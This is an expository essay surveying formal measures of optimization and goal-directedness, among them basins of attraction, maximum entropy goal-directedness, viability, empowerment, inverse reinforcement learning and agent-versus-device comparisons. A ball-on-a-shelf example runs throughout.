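Altair makes a similar point about practice in *Draft: Detecting optimization*. His framework allows any ranking of states, but people who measure optimization are rarely interested in how well a system pursues a random one. They usually have a goal in mind, either because they want to achieve it or because they fear that some other process will interfere with it.

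So the circularity argument fails against scoring, because its opening claim about what a measure is for is false there. But it does show that we can't discover a goal from a high score alone, because the visitor can raise machine B's score by changing the target, and the score gives no reason to prefer one target to another.

The visitor can at least choose the target before looking. Suppose someone puts the ball in a random box every evening. After finding it in box 8 on the first morning, the visitor writes down "box 8" and checks that box on the next four mornings. If the ball is there each time, that is good evidence that something sends it to box 8, because a level shelf with no machine would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of producing that result. But a tilted shelf would produce the same result.

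## Can the goal be read off the system instead?

A visitor who finds the ball in box 8 every morning can test the system by moving the ball during the night, putting a barrier across the shelf or propping up one end. If the ball still ends up in box 8, the visitor has learned where the system tends to go without having to supply a goal.

### Targets that survive disturbance

*The ground of optimization* bases its definition on tests like these. Flint calls the broad set of starting configurations the basin of attraction, and the target set has to be small by comparison. With machine A running, every box is in the basin and the target is box 1, whereas machine B's target is box 8. The definition therefore distinguishes the two machines, which entropy reduction could not do, and it does so without using the owner's ranking.

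Flint's definition also excludes some systems that might seem to qualify. Billiard balls eventually come to rest, but moving one mid-roll changes where they all stop. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. Daniel Filan, a critic of earlier definitions, pointed out that some of them would count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water molecules in a small region. Flint's definition doesn't count it, because the water starts inside the bottle and any molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. The universe moves toward maximum entropy, but nearly all its possible configurations are already close to that maximum, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin.

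A ball in a valley and a growing tree both qualify, and Flint accepts both. The tilted shelf also qualifies. In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system settles into from many starting points, and Flint says that an optimizing system is any system with one or more attractors. *Defining optimization* lists this as a difficult case, since people are usually interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and many attractors are neither.

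Flint treats the difference between a slope and a robot as one of degree. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier that would stop a rolling ball. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, whereas no tiny change to the valley would send the ball there. But the robot, unlike the valley, has wires, and cutting one stops it from working. Which system seems more robust depends on which disturbances the visitor tries. The visitor also has to choose how long to watch, because every machine in a sealed room eventually decays.

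The target belongs to the whole system rather than to any one part. Filan asks whether a man's liver is an optimizer for money, since he could not earn any without it. Flint replies that this is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Assigning the target to the whole system avoids Demski's problem of having to find the agent first, but it doesn't settle whether the goal belongs to the machine or the shelf.

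### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues turn this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

They start with a candidate utility function U and work out what behaviour it predicts. They don't want to assume that the system is good at pursuing U, so they consider every level of expected utility that it could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it with the most random choices, because any other policy would build in extra assumptions. For a single decision, these policies have the form

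π_β(a) = 2^(β E[U|a]) / Z

where E[U|a] is the expected utility of action a in the present situation and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is zero, the choice is random. A large positive β means that the system nearly always takes the best action, and a large negative β means that it nearly always takes the worst. With n possible actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a) − log₂(1/n)]

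The average is over the system's actual decisions, so the score is the number of bits per decision that we save by predicting them from U instead of guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese to its left or right, and moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Then β = 1 gives this probability exactly, since 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8. Describing each move with this prediction takes 0.72 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate.

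We can score the machines in the same way if we treat the final box as the machine's choice and use the owner's utilities of 8 down to 1. Machines A and C then score 3 and 1.6 bits, the same as under the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure, because among policies with a given expected utility, the most random one also diverges least from random choice. Machine B scores 3 bits here instead of −3 because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give policies with negative β a negative score, but for simplicity they don't.

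If the utility function is unknown, the measure uses the highest score that any function in a chosen family achieves. Suppose the family contains every utility function over the eight boxes. One of them, u(x) = log₂ p(x), predicts a machine's distribution p perfectly (if p has zeros, other functions come as close as we like). The score is then 3 − H(p), which is the entropy reduction, so A and B tie. Now suppose the family contains only utility functions that depend on whether the ball is in box 1. Machine A still scores 3 bits, but B scores only log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits, because the family can predict only that B avoids box 1.

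The boxes are an extreme case because the machine's action and its outcome are the same thing. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions if the family is flexible enough, so they recommend defining goals over other variables, such as the states the actions lead to. Somebody still has to choose those variables, and a system pursuing something they left out may get a misleadingly low score.

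Searching a flexible family of goals can also pick out the wrong one. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge, and always acted optimally for a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the agent's score for its true goal fell, because more policies would have done well, but its score for a flexible family of goals stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its route better than the true goal did.

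Means can also look like ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the target. So a system that steers toward a result next week, and can affect it only through tomorrow's state, scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow. This helps to detect goals early, but it makes the scores a poor guide to the system's ultimate goals.

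### Objections and later versions

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. The mouse can't affect whether it gets any, so all its possible policies score zero. They argue that since zero is also the maximum score here, every policy is equally goal-directed toward cheese. The example doesn't seem very damaging, because a score of zero correctly indicates that the maze provides no evidence about whether the mouse is pursuing cheese.

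Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals would lead to the same run, and we can't list in advance every distinction that might matter. They also imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse moves away, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. The measure assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't reason about it, and more realistic models quickly require too much computation.

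In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that separates an agent's goal-directedness from its ability. They estimate what the agent is capable of, then compare its behaviour with the best it could do with those capabilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports their finding that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over between tasks. Their method starts from a task that somebody has specified.

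Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define an agent as something that responds rationally to a utility function in every context, where a context includes how the rest of the system works. They point out that everything is then an agent, because any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts. To test machine B, for example, a visitor could rewire its controls and see whether it pulls a different lever. This requirement excludes things that never adapt, but as written, it still lets something that does adapt count as an agent with a constant utility function, so we also have to rule out constant functions.

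Their work is also relevant to Flint's point about whole systems. In a common design for learning programs, an actor chooses actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic learns to predict rewards accurately. Neither part maximizes reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues show that a simpler model, which treats the pair as a single reward-maximizing agent, correctly describes their combined behavior.

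### Survival as a goal

Another approach is to look for a goal that comes with being a certain kind of system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, choose continued existence. They want to say when information is meaningful to a system itself, as opposed to a scientist who has assigned it a utility function. They score the system by its viability, which they define as the negative entropy of its state after some period τ:

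V = −H(X_τ)

We can find out which information matters by scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings and measuring how much viability falls. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year. If we move birds that have hidden food to random places in the forest, they can't find their food and more die. In a simulation, an agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one has food. That knowledge amounts to 2.32 bits (log₂ 5), but only 1.37 of them matter, because the agent can eat immediately if the food is in any of the middle three locations. Scrambling all the information reduces the agent's viability by 22.1 bits.

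The agent loses viability by starving only because the model represents death as many possible states, which gives it high entropy. If every dead agent ended up in exactly the same state, certain death would have zero entropy and so the highest possible viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that a system with low entropy can still be unlikely to be in a state where it can maintain itself. They also note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its viability while turning into something else. They can still show that when few states are viable, a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in one of them.

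They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, as well as the period, the starting distribution and the boundary of the system. They argue that viability is still far more universal than an ordinary utility function, because nearly every goal requires survival. This is reasonable, but if nearly every goal requires survival, we can't use viability to identify which of those goals a system has. We could instead use the probability of staying within a set of viable states, but we would then have to specify the set, and they consider this incredibly difficult even for a bacterium. They suggest that we might derive the set from the system's attractors, which would take us back to Flint's approach.

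### Long-run behaviour as a preference

Theorists of the free-energy principle answer the dark-room problem by appealing to a creature's expectations, which they sometimes infer from its long-run behaviour. Many systems settle into a steady state, in which the probability of finding them in each state no longer changes. The states a system visits most often are then the least surprising, and the theorists treat them as the states the system prefers.

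To turn a distribution g over observations into utilities, we can take logarithms, as with Wentworth's target distribution. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds them up over a whole trajectory:

u = Σ log g(xₜ)

The steady-state reading sets g to the system's own long-run frequencies. If something keeps shaking the ball loose from the three holes in its hill, and the ball spends 10/16, 5/16 and 1/16 of its time in them, the utilities of the holes are −0.68, −1.68 and −4 bits.

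We can't treat movement toward such a target as evidence of steering. Suppose each state depends only on the one before, under fixed rules. Let p be the present distribution and p* the steady state. Each step leaves p* unchanged and, as in the proof of the fellowship theorem, cannot increase the divergence D(p||p*), whether or not anything in the system has a goal. A drop of ink spreading through a glass of water therefore passes this test as well as an animal does. The objection that people can expect an illness without wanting one also applies here, since a chronic illness is part of a patient's long-run behaviour.

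### Keeping options open

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that would save designers from having to invent a utility function for each new case. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its next n actions could carry to its own sensors:

E = max I(Aₙ; Sₜ₊ₙ), taken over all ways of choosing the actions

Here Aₙ is the sequence of n actions and Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading afterwards. If the actions have deterministic effects that the agent can fully observe, this quantity is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n actions.

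Suppose an agent can move the ball one box to the left or right, or leave it alone. With two moves, it can get the ball from box 1 to any of three boxes, so its empowerment there is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. From boxes 3 to 6 it can reach five boxes, which gives 2.32 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore keep the ball near the middle of the shelf. If the agent plans seven moves ahead instead, it can get the ball from any box to any other, so its empowerment is 3 bits in every box and it has no preference.

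*On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) tested whether empowerment picks out states that matter in the world as a whole. It compared empowerment with closeness centrality, which is high for states with short routes to all the others. In one test, an agent moved on a grid containing a box it could push. Empowerment correlated strongly with centrality and was higher near the box, where the agent could change the box's position as well as its own. When the box was too far away to reach within the horizon of n moves, empowerment was the same everywhere. In a network of 400,000 states, a long enough horizon let the agent reach almost any state from any other, so empowerment again differed little between states.

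Calculating centrality requires a map of the whole world, while empowerment can approximate it using only local information. But the result depends on the horizon and on the agent's sensors and actuators. Anthony and colleagues argue that evolution has already chosen suitable sensors and actuators for living things. If so, the body contains part of the goal. Empowerment is also a measure of how useful a position would be for many different goals, not of which goal an agent has. For example, the middle of the shelf is an equally good starting point whether the agent wants box 1 or box 8.

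### Behaviour and simplicity do not fix a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" because infinitely many reward functions could explain what an expert does. Researchers usually narrow the choice by assuming that the expert is rational, or rational apart from random mistakes.

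Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to infer both R and p, and any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces the observed policy.

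The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. For machine B, consider three explanations:

- B doesn't care about anything, and its planner always chooses box 8.
- B gets a reward of 1 for choosing box 8, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward.
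- B gets a reward of −1 for choosing box 8 and 0 for any other box, and its planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

We can construct explanations like these for any policy by adding a few lines of code to a description of the policy. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy. All three are therefore close to the simplest possible. An explanation that people would find reasonable probably takes longer to describe, because it has to specify how much of each choice is preference and how much is bias. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after seeing irrelevant numbers, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is an informal conjecture.

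They have a firmer argument that behavior alone can't show whether a system is pursuing an outcome or avoiding it. If a planner p and a reward R explain a policy, so do the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before choosing. The new explanation is at most slightly longer. For example, a superb chess player may want to win and plan well, or want to lose and plan as badly as possible. Both explanations predict the same moves in every position, so watching more games can't decide between them. Someone who acts on an inferred reward also can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

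The result depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the correct explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can express operations like reversing a sign in a short program, which seems fair. People still often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone.

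### What extra assumptions can do

Fixing the planner removes much of the difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is a perfect maximizer, generalizes perfectly to new environments, and acts in environments that the observer can fully observe and design. Maximum entropy goal-directedness makes a weaker assumption, that the system follows a policy of the form π_β, but it allows β to be negative. Negative values of β bring back the reversed explanation, so machines A and B tie.

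With a planner fixed, penalizing complicated goals becomes useful. Yudkowsky's test does this by requiring a goal to shorten the description of later events by more than the length of stating the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention such a penalty as an alternative to keeping a system's own actions out of its goals. The penalty counts against a goal fitted to every accident of a system's behaviour, but it doesn't help distinguish the right goal from an equally simple wrong one.

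New disturbances can separate some of those explanations. Machine B might be aiming for box 8, the box nearest the window or the lowest point. The visitor can turn the shelf around, raise one end, and see which goal still predicts where the ball goes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this kind of test might distinguish true goals from ones that only happen to fit the original conditions. Their measure can't do this because it scores predictions under the system's normal operating conditions. No disturbance can separate explanations that predict the same response to every disturbance, such as the two for the chess player.

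Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also consider the possibility that a system has no goal. They compare two kinds of description for predicting what a system will do. A device description lists the system's response to each input. In an agent description, the system has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for it. They give each kind a prior probability of one half, then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities according to how well each kind predicts the system's behaviour.

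A stone's curved fall is easier to predict from Newton's laws than by assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground. A program that plays Go well may contain a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description of it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond to the square in front of it and to its own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ sets of rules. An agent could have any of the four balloons as its goal. The table gives the number of bits needed to describe the triangle's moves under each explanation, and the better explanation is the one that needs fewer bits.

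| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaching a balloon by a slow route | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moving at random | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was hard enough to reach that a goal was still the better explanation.

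These results depend on which goals are on the list. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, and a triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, although one might say that it wanted to avoid them. The fourth row of the table assumes that agents may change their minds. If they can't, the agent description takes 132.9 bits and the device description is shorter. The results also depend on the penalty for complexity. If we penalize a device for the time it takes to compute its moves but don't penalize an agent for the time it takes to plan, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They describe the final probability as subjective because it includes the observer's background knowledge and biases.

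The comparison does give the visitor a reason to use barriers and props. If the ball rolls into box 8 every night, "the shelf slopes" and "something wants the ball in box 8" are about equally good explanations. But suppose the visitor raises the low end of the shelf, blocks the ball's path and hides the ball in a drawer, and still finds it in box 8 each morning. Describing the system as a device now takes another rule for each obstacle, while the goal can still be stated in a few words.
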